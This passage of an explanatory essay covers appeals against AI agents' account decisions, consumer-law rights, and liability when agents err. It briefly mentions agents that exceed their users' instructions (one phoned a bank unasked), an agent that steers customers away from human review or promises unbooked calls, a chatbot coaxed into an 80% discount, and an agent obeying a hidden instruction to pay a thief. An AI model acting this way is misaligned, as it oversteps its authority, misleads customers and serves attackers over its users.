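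The customer can now see that her payment history isn't the problem. If her bank rejected the payment because she had just changed her address, she knows to mention it. If she thinks moving house should count, she can argue that instead.

Code should fill in the amount, the dates and the condition she failed from the stored record, not from the model's own account.

Listing the accepted reasons for waiving a fee makes it easier for customers to lie. But when the fee is $15 and the company waives it at most once a year, a few invented illnesses do less harm than leaving honest customers to guess. A fraud freeze is different, because a thief who learns which calls triggered it can avoid them next time. The ICO's report on recruitment software, *Transparency and safeguards*, accepts that employers needn't give candidates information that would help them game the system. The phone company could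 tell the customer that it froze her account because of unusual calls abroad, and ask whether she made them, without revealing how many calls set off the alert.

Customers also need a notice when the agent grants a request. If the agent misheard a customer and moved her to a plan that costs $20 more a month, a message the same day lets her object before the first higher bill.

### From "Ask a person" to a corrected account

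Ordinary website code should show the "Ask a person" button after every refusal and open a case directly in the advisers' queue. If the agent controls access to its own reviewers, it may misunderstand the request, try to talk the customer out of it, or promise a call that nobody has booked. The agent can help the customer write down an objection, but it shouldn't be able to close the case. Passing the case to another model with the same policy and data isn't much of a review, because that model may well repeat the mistake.

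The customer also needs a way to reach the company that doesn't depend on what she has lost. If her line is off, she can't call the company or receive a code by text. If a thief has changed her login, she can't open the chat. A shop, a postal address and a number that she can call from someone else's phone cover most of these cases.

Before an adviser opens the case, code can check the facts again. If the missing payment has since arrived, the code can restart the line without waiting for an adviser. This automatic recheck should be able to grant the request but never refuse it, so that an adviser reviews every case it doesn't grant.

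The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its draft guidance, uses the term "human intervention" for a legally required review. The reviewer needs the same authority, training and data as a person involved before the decision, and must consider any evidence the customer has added. Spot checks can't replace this review, because the customer must be able to start it herself.

The adviser reviewing the late fee should see the bill, the waiver history, the policy and both of the customer's messages, and decide for herself before she sees the agent's decision. She also needs permission to remove the $15 without asking a supervisor. If advisers need a busy supervisor's approval to reverse a refusal but not to uphold it, they will tend to uphold it. If an adviser approved the original refusal, a different adviser should review it.

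The ICO gives a company up to one month to reply, which the company can extend by two more if the request is complex or the customer has made several. It must tell the customer about the extension and the reason within the first month. These limits are far too long for someone without a phone, who would lose about $1,200 in a month at $40 a day in missed shifts. The phone company should therefore set its own deadlines based on how much harm waiting does, such as two hours for a line that is off and a week for a fee, and put the fee on hold until it replies.

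If the adviser agrees with the customer, the correction has to cover everything that followed from the refusal. The company removes the $15, recalls the debt from any collector and corrects any report it has made to a credit agency. If she paid on time and the payment system was slow, the fee was never due, so the company should record its removal as a correction and not count it as her one waiver for the year.

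If the adviser agrees with the agent, the reply should address the information the customer added. A reply that says only "We have reviewed your case and our decision stands" leaves her unsure whether anyone read about the rejected bank payment. The adviser should also tell her where she can complain next.

### Finding the others with the same problem

A reviewer who changes a decision should record why, because the reason determines who else the company has to look for:

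| Why the reviewer changed the refusal | Whose cases to search |
|---|---|
| The agent relied on an old balance | Customers it refused whose payment appeared within the next day or two |
| The agent missed or misread a rule | Customers it refused under that rule while the same version of the prompt was in use |
| The reviewer took a different view of the reason | Customers it refused for the same reason, once a manager has settled the question |
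| The customer supplied new evidence | Usually nobody, unless the agent should have asked for it |

The search should go back to the date the fault began, not the date of the complaint. An adviser should check perhaps 50 of the cases it finds before the company credits all of them, because a careless search for 200 wrong refusals can lead to 2,000 wrong grants. The company should then correct the accounts and tell the customers, without making each of them appeal. It can leave small mistakes in customers' favour uncorrected.

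Some harm is harder to put right this way. For example, the search may find a customer whose line has been off for three weeks. She may have bought a contract elsewhere, so someone should contact her before restarting a service she would have to pay for.

### Rights in the UK and the EU

The UK's move from prohibiting most significant decisions by software alone to allowing them with safeguards took effect on 5 February 2026, as Leiu (2026) explains in *Automated decision-making*. Unless special category data is involved, a company may now base them on any of the ordinary legal grounds for handling personal data except one, called recognised legitimate interest. In return, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, headed *Safeguards for automated decision-making*, requires measures that:

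- give the person information about the decision
- let her make representations, which means putting her side of the case
- let her obtain human intervention from the company
- let her contest the decision.

The ICO wants the company to explain the outcome in the customer's own case, including the factors that contributed to it, whether the company profiled her, and whether another organisation's data influenced the outcome. A general description of the system in a privacy policy doesn't meet the requirement for information. When the company tells her the decision, it must explain how to challenge it. The ICO also expects companies to apply the safeguards consistently, so an adviser can't offer a review only to customers who sound upset.

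In the EU, Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies when a company bases such a decision on a contract or on the customer's explicit consent. The customer then has the right to human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. The ICO said these safeguards "cannot be token gestures" when it was applying the same rule. Unlike the UK's list, Article 22(3) doesn't mention information about the individual decision. EU customers get that through Article 15, which gives people access to their data and to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

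In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what a company has to tell a customer about an automated decision, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her as a poor risk. The court held that the customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because few people could understand it. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

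The good notice for the late fee already includes a similar explanation, that an illness would have changed the outcome. For a credit score, the explanation might be that the customer would have passed the check if she had lived at her address for two years instead of four months. A company can honestly give such an explanation only if it has confirmed by testing that this change alone reverses the decision.

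### The EU's unfinished changes to Article 22

The Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed softening it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. The article would have stated that companies may make the automated decisions it covers if they meet certain conditions. It would also have confirmed that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The second change matters to the phone company because an adviser could always have decided whether to restart a line.

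National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have changed their position. Their first compromise text left the change out, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed it. A version from 21 May, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the customer's "right not to be subject" to such decisions. It moved the point about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026), whose think tank had lobbied for looser rules, considers that point the most useful part of the Commission's rewrite and regrets the move.

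The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, replacing the May draft. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. In June, two parliamentary committees published a joint draft that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the two institutions agree, companies have to follow Article 22 as it stands.

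### US rules and the $15 gap

The United States has no general federal right to challenge an automated decision, so a customer's rights depend on the kind of transaction. Regulation E provides for the investigation and provisional credit described earlier when a customer disputes an electronic transfer. Regulation B, which applies to lenders, entitles someone who is refused credit to the specific main reasons, but not to have a person reconsider the decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a customer obtain and dispute the credit report behind a refusal. California's rules on automated decisions are due to apply from January 2027 to businesses that use software to make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care. These businesses will generally have to let people opt out or appeal to a person.

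A refused late-fee waiver falls outside most of this:

| Rule | What it gives the customer | A refused $15 waiver, phone still working |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information, representations, human intervention, a way to contest | Probably not covered, because it isn't significant |
| EU GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, a way to contest | Probably not covered, for the same reason |
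| US Regulation E | Investigation and, usually, provisional credit | Not covered, because she isn't disputing a transfer |
| US Regulation B | Specific reasons for refusing credit | Probably not covered |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | The credit report and a way to dispute it | Not covered unless the company used a credit report |
| California's 2027 rules | Notice, an explanation, an opt-out or human appeal | Not covered, because phone fees aren't on the list |

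A refusal based only on a count of earlier waivers probably also fails a second part of the UK test. That part excludes software that only applies a rule that a person set, as Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM some relaxations but no free pass* points out.

In the UK and the EU, the customer can ask for a copy of her data and have inaccurate entries corrected, however small the decision. UK phone customers can take an unresolved complaint to an independent dispute scheme free of charge. Contract and consumer law apply everywhere, but few people will go to court over $15. For most small account actions, the company's own procedure is therefore the only practical remedy.

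The phone company will need that procedure anyway for customers whose lines are off. Opening it to everyone else adds review time but requires no new system, and the company won't have to decide in each case whether a refusal was significant.

### What people want from an appeal

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision about them. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer, and they considered human review with participation the fairest. Some of their reasons were practical, since they thought a person was more likely to understand their situation or decide in their favour, but they also mentioned dignity.

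Offering an appeal doesn't necessarily make people feel better about the decision. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports an online experiment on social media moderation that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of them improved people's sense of control or their views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness.

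The two findings are compatible, because people can prefer one kind of review to another and still distrust the company that runs it. Neither study involved a refund or a phone line. The experiment gives the phone company a reason to judge its appeals by how many wrong refusals they correct and how quickly, rather than by a satisfaction survey.

Vaccaro and colleagues also read the appeals that people wrote. Many objected to more than the decision, such as the use of automation or inconsistency across the system. The phone customer may likewise accept that the agent applied the policy correctly but still think moving house should count. If the only question on the form is "What did we get wrong?", the customer has nowhere to raise this objection. The adviser should be able to pass it to whoever is responsible for the policy and tell the customer what that person decides.

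### Complaints about reaching a human

Surveys and complaints both show that people feel strongly about being left to deal with a machine. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that 91% of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. That figure measures people's concerns, which may differ from their experience.

The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a North American network of non-profit organisations that handles complaints about businesses, published a study of customers' experiences on 25 June 2026, the date that Brown (2026) gives in *90% of BBB customer reviews that mention AI services express negative experience*. KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* reports the yearly counts for AI and automation:

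| Year | Complaints | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22,351 | 3,840 |
| 2024 | 25,372 | 6,061 |
| 2025 | 33,809 | 6,631 |

Over 90% of nearly 20,000 reviews since 2023 that mentioned AI were negative. Many customers said they were confused, couldn't get a problem solved, or felt ignored by the company when they couldn't reach a person.

These people chose to write, so the 90% doesn't measure the share of AI conversations that go badly. Suppose a million customers deal with an agent and 95% are satisfied. If one in 100 of the dissatisfied customers writes a review that mentions AI, and one in 20,000 of the satisfied ones does, there will be 500 negative reviews and about 48 positive ones. About 91% of the reviews will be negative, although only 5% of the customers were dissatisfied. Satisfied customers may not even notice that they dealt with an AI.

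Complaints rose by 51% between 2023 and 2025, but companies also used much more AI, so the rate per conversation may have risen or fallen. The BBB's categories cover automation in general, and many complaints involved online retail and technology firms. The totals don't show how many complaints concerned a wrong decision on an account.

The reviews are better evidence of how things go wrong than of how often they do. Lisa Swanson, who runs the BBB in central New England, told Stolz in *BBB Study* that "AI isn't necessarily the problem". According to KRCU, the BBB advises businesses to offer to connect customers with a person after a set time and to create a clear route for serious complaints. A fixed time suits a customer with a billing question, but when a customer's phone service is off, the company should offer a person as soon as the AI agent is about to refuse their request.

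### Why few appeals prove little

A company can't prove that its agent is accurate by pointing to a low number of successful appeals, because many customers who are wrongly refused may never appeal. Suppose the phone company's agent refuses 10,000 requests and 600 of those refusals are wrong. Thirty of the 600 customers appeal, and 24 of them win. A manager who divides 24 by 10,000 gets an error rate of 0.24%, but the true rate is 6%, which is 25 times as high.

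Two losses produce the gap. Only 5% of the wrongly refused customers appealed, and the reviewers recognised only 80% of the mistakes that reached them:

600 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 24

The company sees only the 24. It can't work backwards to the 600 without knowing the other two numbers, and appeals alone reveal neither.

Changes in the number of successful appeals can also mislead the company. If it hides the "Ask a person" button and only ten of the 600 appeal, eight win, and the apparent error rate falls by two-thirds without the agent getting any better. If clearer notices bring 120 appeals and 96 successes, the apparent error rate quadruples, although the company has corrected four times as many mistakes. A manager whose bonus depends on few successful appeals therefore has an incentive to write vague notices.

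The share of appeals that succeed is also an unreliable measure of how often the agent is wrong. If 70 customers whom the agent rightly refused also appeal and lose, 24 of 100 appeals succeed. If 270 such customers appeal and lose, 24 of 300 succeed, and the share drops to 8% even though the agent has made the same 600 mistakes. Rare reversals therefore don't show that a system works, although the ICO is right that frequent ones may point to a faulty system.

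The customers who appeal also aren't typical. Suppose 100 of the 600 don't read English well, and one of them (1%) appeals, compared with 29 of the other 500 (5.8%). If the company then fixes only the faults it learns about through appeals, it will mostly fix those that affect confident customers.

The random sample of refusals doesn't have this problem. A sample of 300 refusals would include about 18 wrong ones. Even if the reviewers again missed one in five, they would find about 14 and estimate the error rate at almost 5%, which is much closer to the true rate than 0.24%.

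### Appeals or audits

Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on individual appeals. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people in the US should have a right to contest automated decisions about them. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, is sceptical of relying on appeals in social media moderation. She argues that platforms make so many decisions that correcting them one by one does little about the choices that cause the errors, and that regulators should look at the design of the whole system.

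The late-fee numbers partly support both arguments. Reviewing all 100 appeals costs $500, at $5 each, and gets 24 customers their money, at about $21 per correction. Reviewing the sample of 300 costs $1,500 and corrects about 14 refusals, at roughly $107 each. Appeals are the cheaper way to find an individual mistake because the people who appeal are more likely than average to have been wronged. They can also supply facts that an auditor would not find in the record, such as the rejected bank payment.

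But 576 of the 600 wrongly refused customers get nothing from the appeals. For them, it matters more whether the company learns the error rate, finds the cause and corrects every affected account. Douek's argument about social media is strongest for these customers, and it applies to agents because an agent can repeat one mistake across thousands of accounts.

If a company only runs audits, an individual customer has no way to get her line back quickly. The company would also break the law in the UK and the EU where the decisions are significant. Audits and appeals work best together when a successful appeal starts a search for similar errors, and when the audit's random sample includes refusals that nobody challenged.

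### The case against a human review for everyone

Human review of small decisions can cost far more than it returns to customers. Suppose the "Ask a person" button is so easy to use that half of the 10,000 refused customers press it, including 300 of the 600 with a good case. The company pays $25,000 for 5,000 reviews. If reviewers recognise 80% of the mistakes, 240 customers get back $3,600 in total. The company will recover the difference, probably through higher prices for customers who paid on time.

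Reviewing appeals also delays other customers. Two advisers who each take ten minutes per case need five hours to clear 60 late-fee appeals. Advisers can protect customers without service by taking their cases first, but a customer with a good case about a fee still has to wait, mostly behind people who will lose their appeals.

Appeals also favour persistent customers. Suppose one reviewer in ten will waive a $15 fee for anyone who asks politely. A customer who can start a new review after every refusal has a 41% chance of finding such a reviewer within five attempts (1 − 0.9⁵). An equally deserving customer who accepts the first refusal pays the fee. The persistent customer may simply have more free time or more practice at arguing with companies.

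These objections are good reasons to limit reviews of small fees, but not of decisions that leave someone without a phone or an account. The law requires a person to be available for many of those decisions, and the harm would usually justify the $5. Before removing the button for small fees, the company can use a clear notice to discourage appeals that can't succeed, for example by showing a customer that she had a waiver in July. The automatic recheck can settle cases where only a fact has changed. The company can also limit customers to one review per decision, with another only if they bring new evidence.

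The search for others refused on the same ground also helps customers who are less persistent. If one customer persuades the company that moving house is a good reason for paying late, the rest get their $15 back without having to argue for it.

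## Deciding who bears the loss when an agent is wrong

A customer who wins an appeal over a late fee gets her $15 back, but the mistake may have cost her more than that. For example, she may have missed ten shifts because her phone line was wrongly cut off. A mistake may also be in the customer's favour, and the company may want back $400 that she has already spent. If she used her own agent, its maker may also be at fault.

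### The company's agent

The CMA told UK businesses in March 2026 that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law may have to compensate the customers affected and can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, though one wrong refusal of a late-fee waiver is very unlikely to lead to a fine that large.

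In its example of a refund agent, the CMA wants someone with suitable experience to review the agent's conversations regularly and check that each decision reflects what the customer asked for and the time limit that applies. UK shoppers who buy online usually have 14 days to change their minds, but 30 days to reject faulty goods for a full refund. An agent that applied the 14-day limit to a kettle that broke on day 20 would wrongly refuse the refund, and the shop would still owe it to the customer.

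A company can try to recover its loss from the agent's supplier, but only as far as their contract allows. Suppose a supplier's update causes a phone company's agent to waive 4,000 fees by mistake, at a cost of $60,000. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's charges of $24,000, the phone company bears at least $36,000.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a death in his family. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. He applied in time and enclosed a death certificate, as Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*. But the airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications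 after travel.

Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to another page of its website, which gave the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada was therefore liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that someone reasonably relies on and suffers a loss as a result. The tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages and C$161.14 in interest and fees.

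The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned what a chatbot said rather than an action on an account. Moffatt had to show that he relied on the false statement. But if the phone company's agent wrongly charges a customer $15, she can simply argue that her contract doesn't allow the charge.

*Moffatt* applies more closely when the agent's message doesn't match the ledger. If the agent tells a customer that it has removed a $15 fee, but the credit fails and the company charges her another fee for not paying the first, she has relied on a false statement much as Moffatt did.

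### An 80% discount from a chatbot

An employee who exceeds her instructions can still bind her employer if the employer's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe she may do what she did. This is called apparent authority, as distinct from actual authority, which is what the employer has allowed her to do. A customer can't see the $250 limit in the phone company's policy check, so a $260 refund may be within the agent's apparent authority even though it exceeds the actual limit.

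Hinojosa argues that companies should be liable for their chatbots because a company chooses to use a chatbot, brands it and controls how it works, while a customer can't tell which promises the company has approved. She rejects the objection that this would discourage innovation, because a company that avoids liability only shifts the cost of its mistakes to customers.

Her main example comes from an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026. The owner of a small UK business wrote that a customer had spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and raise it to 80%. The chatbot produced a code, which the checkout rejected. The customer then paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and put the code in the order comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

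The customer's case for apparent authority looks weak. The shop put the chatbot on its website, so a customer could reasonably expect it to answer questions and perhaps offer a small discount. But few people would believe that a shop lets its chatbot take 80% off the price after an hour of bargaining, and the failed discount code was a further warning. The customer would have had a much better case if the chatbot had offered 10% unprompted and the checkout had accepted the code.

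The theory also has a technical difficulty, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. A court that followed this view could treat the chatbot's offer as the shop's own. The shop might then argue that the offer was a mistake and that the customer knew it.

A company can reduce these disputes by stating the agent's limits in the chat, for example that it can waive one late fee a year and that only staff can agree to anything else. A general warning that the AI may make mistakes is much less useful, because it doesn't help a customer judge whether a particular promise is a mistake.

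### Taking back a wrong grant

In 2003, a Singapore website mistakenly offered a printer worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. In *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall.com*, the courts refused to enforce the sales because the buyers knew the price was a mistake. A customer who gets a waiver by inventing a hospital stay is in an even weaker position, because she caused the mistake.

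In English and US law, a company that pays someone by mistake can usually recover the money, but perhaps not all of it if the recipient has honestly changed her position because of the payment. If a phone company refunds an honest customer $200 too much and she spends it on groceries she would have bought anyway, she probably still has to repay it. If she spends it on a trip she would not otherwise have taken, she has a stronger defence.

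A customer may also act on a waived charge. Suppose the agent wrongly waives a $180 charge for leaving a contract early, and the customer then signs with another phone company. Reinstating the charge would leave her owing $180 for a choice she might not have made otherwise. A court might prevent this under the doctrine of estoppel, which can stop someone from going back on a promise or statement that another person has reasonably relied on. The details vary between countries and US states.

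The phone company should therefore check what the customer has done since receiving a grant before reversing it. If she hasn't noticed a duplicate credit, the company can tell her and then correct it. If she has relied on a grant that looked genuine, the company should usually bear the loss, because its own agent made the mistake and she had no way to check it.

### How a customer's agent gets into an account

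Meta's personal agent, Muse, connects to customers' bank accounts through Plaid, a service that passes financial data between companies. According to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), customers either give Plaid their bank password or approve the connection on the bank's own site.

| Route | What the agent can do | What the bank or shop can see | How the customer ends access |
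|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Almost anything she can do | Often only her login | Changes the password |
| Read-only connection | Look at balances and payments | Which service is reading the data | Withdraws consent |
| Revocable grant | The actions she has allowed | An agent acting for her | Switches it off in her account settings |
| Signed payment mandate | Payments within the limits she signed | The agent and its limits | Cancels the mandate before the next payment |

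An agent that uses a customer's password is in effect impersonating the customer, whereas a revocable grant lets the bank or shop deal with the agent separately. The American Express connection in Muse uses such a grant, according to David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, quoted in Blaze Media (2026).

A payment mandate is a digitally signed record of what the customer has approved. For example, she might allow one payment of up to $80 to her phone company before 5 November. Her agent presents the mandate with the payment, and the companies handling the payment check the signature and limits before money moves. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates these records.

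The card networks have similar schemes. Mastercard issues tokens that tie an agent to one user. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer such agents to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records. A valid mandate shows that a payment was within its limits, but the customer may still have wanted something else. If she asked for black shoes and the mandate specifies only "shoes, up to $100", brown ones will pass every check.

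### The banks' findings and new terms

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that large US banks had found AI agents they had not approved inside customers' accounts. Her unnamed sources said that most of the agents had used logins supplied by customers, which generally breaks the banks' rules. Some agents also appeared to go beyond their instructions. Mills told CBS News, for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that one had phoned a bank with a complaint without asking the account holder.

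The report doesn't include the number of these agents or the total of customers' losses. Mills told CBS News that the agents weren't hacking or emptying accounts and were mostly following their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley, which had begun to block outside agents, said it had not seen rogue ones on its systems. Banks often couldn't tell whether a customer had directed an agent's activity, so they may not know how common the problem is. Charles Schwab's chief executive now expects a daily report on how often the broker has blocked agents, according to TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*.

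In November, several banks warned customers that they might have to pay for an agent's mistakes. Citi (2026) added a section on outside AI agents to its online user agreement. If a customer gives an agent her login, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised by her. If the login leaks from the agent to someone else, Citi will treat that person's actions as authorised too. Citi expects her to monitor the agent and accepts no duty to investigate, even if the agent acted against her instructions.

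A new section of Citi's terms makes customers responsible for actions that exceed the agent's authority "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* overlooks this exception when it describes customers as fully at fault even if someone hacks the agent. The section exempts Citi's own AI tools. TechRadar also reports that PNC and Citizens adopted similar terms.

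Ally Bank warned customers by email that an agent could misunderstand instructions or take actions they didn't intend, possibly causing significant losses. Chase warned that it might not be able to reverse authorised transactions. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Black Enterprise, 2026) reports both warnings and adds that such warnings don't automatically override federal law.

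Target changed its terms in March, before launching a shopping assistant that runs on Google's Gemini. Under the new terms, quoted in Futurism's *Damaged Goods*, purchases by the assistant are "considered transactions authorized by you", and customers must report anything they believe was unauthorised. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, records that Target doesn't guarantee that an agent will act exactly as the customer intends. Customers can revoke an agent's access in their account settings. TechSpot concludes that they will have to pay even if the agent orders the wrong item, though that alone wouldn't stop them from returning it under Target's usual policy.

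### An authorised agent and an unintended payment

Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank password and asks it to pay her $80 phone bill. The agent misreads the decimal point and pays $800. She wanted the agent to make a payment, but not for that amount.

Regulation E, the US rule that also provides for provisional credit, limits the customer's loss if the transfer was unauthorised. She loses at most $50 if she reports the transfer within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 if she reports it within 60 days. After that, there is no cap (Consumer Bankers Association, *Agentic AI Payments*, 2026).

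But a transfer generally isn't "unauthorised" if the customer gave her card or password to the person who made it. The regulation's official commentary applies this to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the customer's instructions. She is liable for that person's transfers until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised to make them. Goodwin considers it largely settled that the rule covers AI agents too. On this view, the customer bears the extra $720 unless the phone company returns it.

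The law firm regards the question as nearly settled, but the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, treats it as open. The association asks whether a customer who authorises an AI agent has provided an "access device" under the regulation, and what should happen if the agent exceeds its authority or an attacker takes control of it.

The customer can argue that the exception doesn't apply, because it concerns a "person" to whom she gave access. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. The bank can reply that she gave the password to the agent's maker, which is an organisation. Her case is stronger if she approved only a read-only connection and the agent moved money through it, because she never gave it the means to make a payment.

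The case is different if a thief steals the customer's password from the agent's maker and empties her account, because she didn't give the thief the password. Citi's terms would still treat the transfer as authorised. But the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, on which Regulation E rests, doesn't let a contract waive customers' rights under it, so she would have a strong claim against the bank. Under the official commentary, carelessness doesn't raise her liability, even if she wrote her PIN on her card.

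The hardest case may be an agent that has a customer's password and obeys a hidden instruction to pay a thief. The bank can argue that she gave the agent access, and she can argue that the thief obtained the transfer by fraud. Either way, a customer who stops trusting her agent should tell the bank as well as switch the agent off, because the exception for people she gave access to ends when the bank has notice.

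Regulation Z, a separate rule for credit cards, limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit doesn't apply if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks that arguably includes an agent that exceeds its instructions. Even so, the customer can dispute charges for goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. If her agent orders a $900 phone when she asked it to pay a bill, she may get her money back this way, usually at the shop's expense.

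That gives customers who merely regret a purchase a reason to blame the agent. A shop that loses many such disputes can face penalties from its payment processor or lose its ability to take cards. Large shops can make the agent's maker accept the risk by contract, but small ones may lack the bargaining power to do so.

An agent's choice of payment method can also affect her protection. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents will choose cheaper systems, such as those that use stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), where Regulation E may not apply. If an agent chose such a system to save her $1 in fees, she could lose the right to dispute an $800 payment. The association has an interest in this argument because its members issue the cards that such systems would replace.

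Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which most US states have adopted, the phone company's agent and the customer's agent can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. The customer's agent could therefore commit her to a plan that costs $20 more a month. The phone company should ask her directly to confirm such a change, as it does when its own agent proposes one.

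### Claims against the agent's maker

The customer who lost $720 might try to recover it from the company that made her agent. Goodwin regards this as the main unsettled risk, because no payment statute decides it. A court would look at what she told the agent, how the agent interpreted it, and what records exist.

Those facts may not settle who should bear the loss. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight within all of the traveller's stated limits but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. The traveller can argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition. The agent's maker can answer that nobody can list every condition in advance, and that asking for approval each time would make the agent much less useful.

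A claim may also cost more than it returns. At $300 an hour, a lawyer's fees would exceed $720 in less than two and a half hours. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many people would pursue small claims, because many online services require arbitration and bar customers from suing as a group.

This leaves the loss with the customer, who is least able to prevent it. The bank can at least look for an unusual payment, such as $800 to a company that normally gets $80, and the agent's maker can test its software. The customer can check her account afterwards, but she can't inspect the model. On the other hand, she chose the agent, and a bank that had to refund all the agent's mistakes would probably block agents altogether. A fairer rule would make the agent's maker pay when the agent exceeds recorded limits, and the bank pay when it accepts a payment it could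 see was outside them.

### Whether customers have a right to send agents

In the US, customers have no general right to let an AI agent use their accounts, and companies disagree about whether to allow it. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors in October that outside agents were too risky for clients and the bank. Responding to the Axios report, Sacks said banks should support agents that customers direct, starting with read-only access. He was more cautious about agents that can move money with a customer's login.

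In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a customer can have software do something she may already do by hand. They use an economic model to compare control by the company, control by the customer, and a system in which certified agents get protected access.

The argument against leaving the decision to the company is that nobody may build a good agent if a bank can later block it. Suppose a reliable connection to a bank would cost an agent's maker $6 million and be worth $10 million to customers. Once the maker has spent the money, the bank can demand half of the $10 million for access. The maker expects to receive only $5 million, less than it would spend, so it doesn't build the connection. A bank or shop may also claim to be protecting customers when it wants to protect its own sales. Amazon, for instance, directs customers to its own shopping agent instead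 of outside ones, according to Blaze Media.

Giving customers an unrestricted right creates a different problem. Suppose a safety feature costs an agent's maker $2 million and would prevent $5 million of fraud, of which $4 million would fall on banks and other customers. The feature would save the maker only $1 million, so the maker has no financial reason to add it. Agents can also overload a company's systems or expose other people's data.

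To be certified, an agent would have to show, for example, that its user had authorised it and could revoke its access, and that an auditor could check its actions. A company could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was software, but could still block uncertified ones. In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification could produce better results than either extreme, but the simulations use assumed values and don't measure any real dispute. Much would also depend on who sets the standard, because banks could write one that only their partners can meet.

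Under UK and EU payment law, customers can use a licensed company to start payments from their online bank accounts. If a payment made this way is unauthorised, the bank generally has to refund the customer first and can then recover the money from the licensed company if it was at fault. An ordinary AI agent with a shared password doesn't qualify for this arrangement, but it shows that a customer can let someone else act on her account without having to work out which company made the mistake.

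### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. The bill defines a "custodial user agent" as one with authority to act for a user in a way that is transparent, documented, limited and revocable. Such agents would generally have to record their actions in real time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, would have to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's authority and keeping auditable records.

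In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) objects that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved. In his example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order from her account, the agent's maker has her instruction, and the payment company has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

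Luitel would give each task a random reference number that appears in every company's records. The agent's maker would sign a record linking this number to the user, the agent and the limits she approved. The shop would check those limits before accepting the order. In the shirt example, the shop would find that the user had not allowed a purchase and would stop it. AP2 provides some of these records, but Luitel points out that it doesn't determine who bears the loss.

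NIST has begun related work, but the first stage it proposed in February excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. An agent that a customer uses to deal with a bank usually falls into this group.

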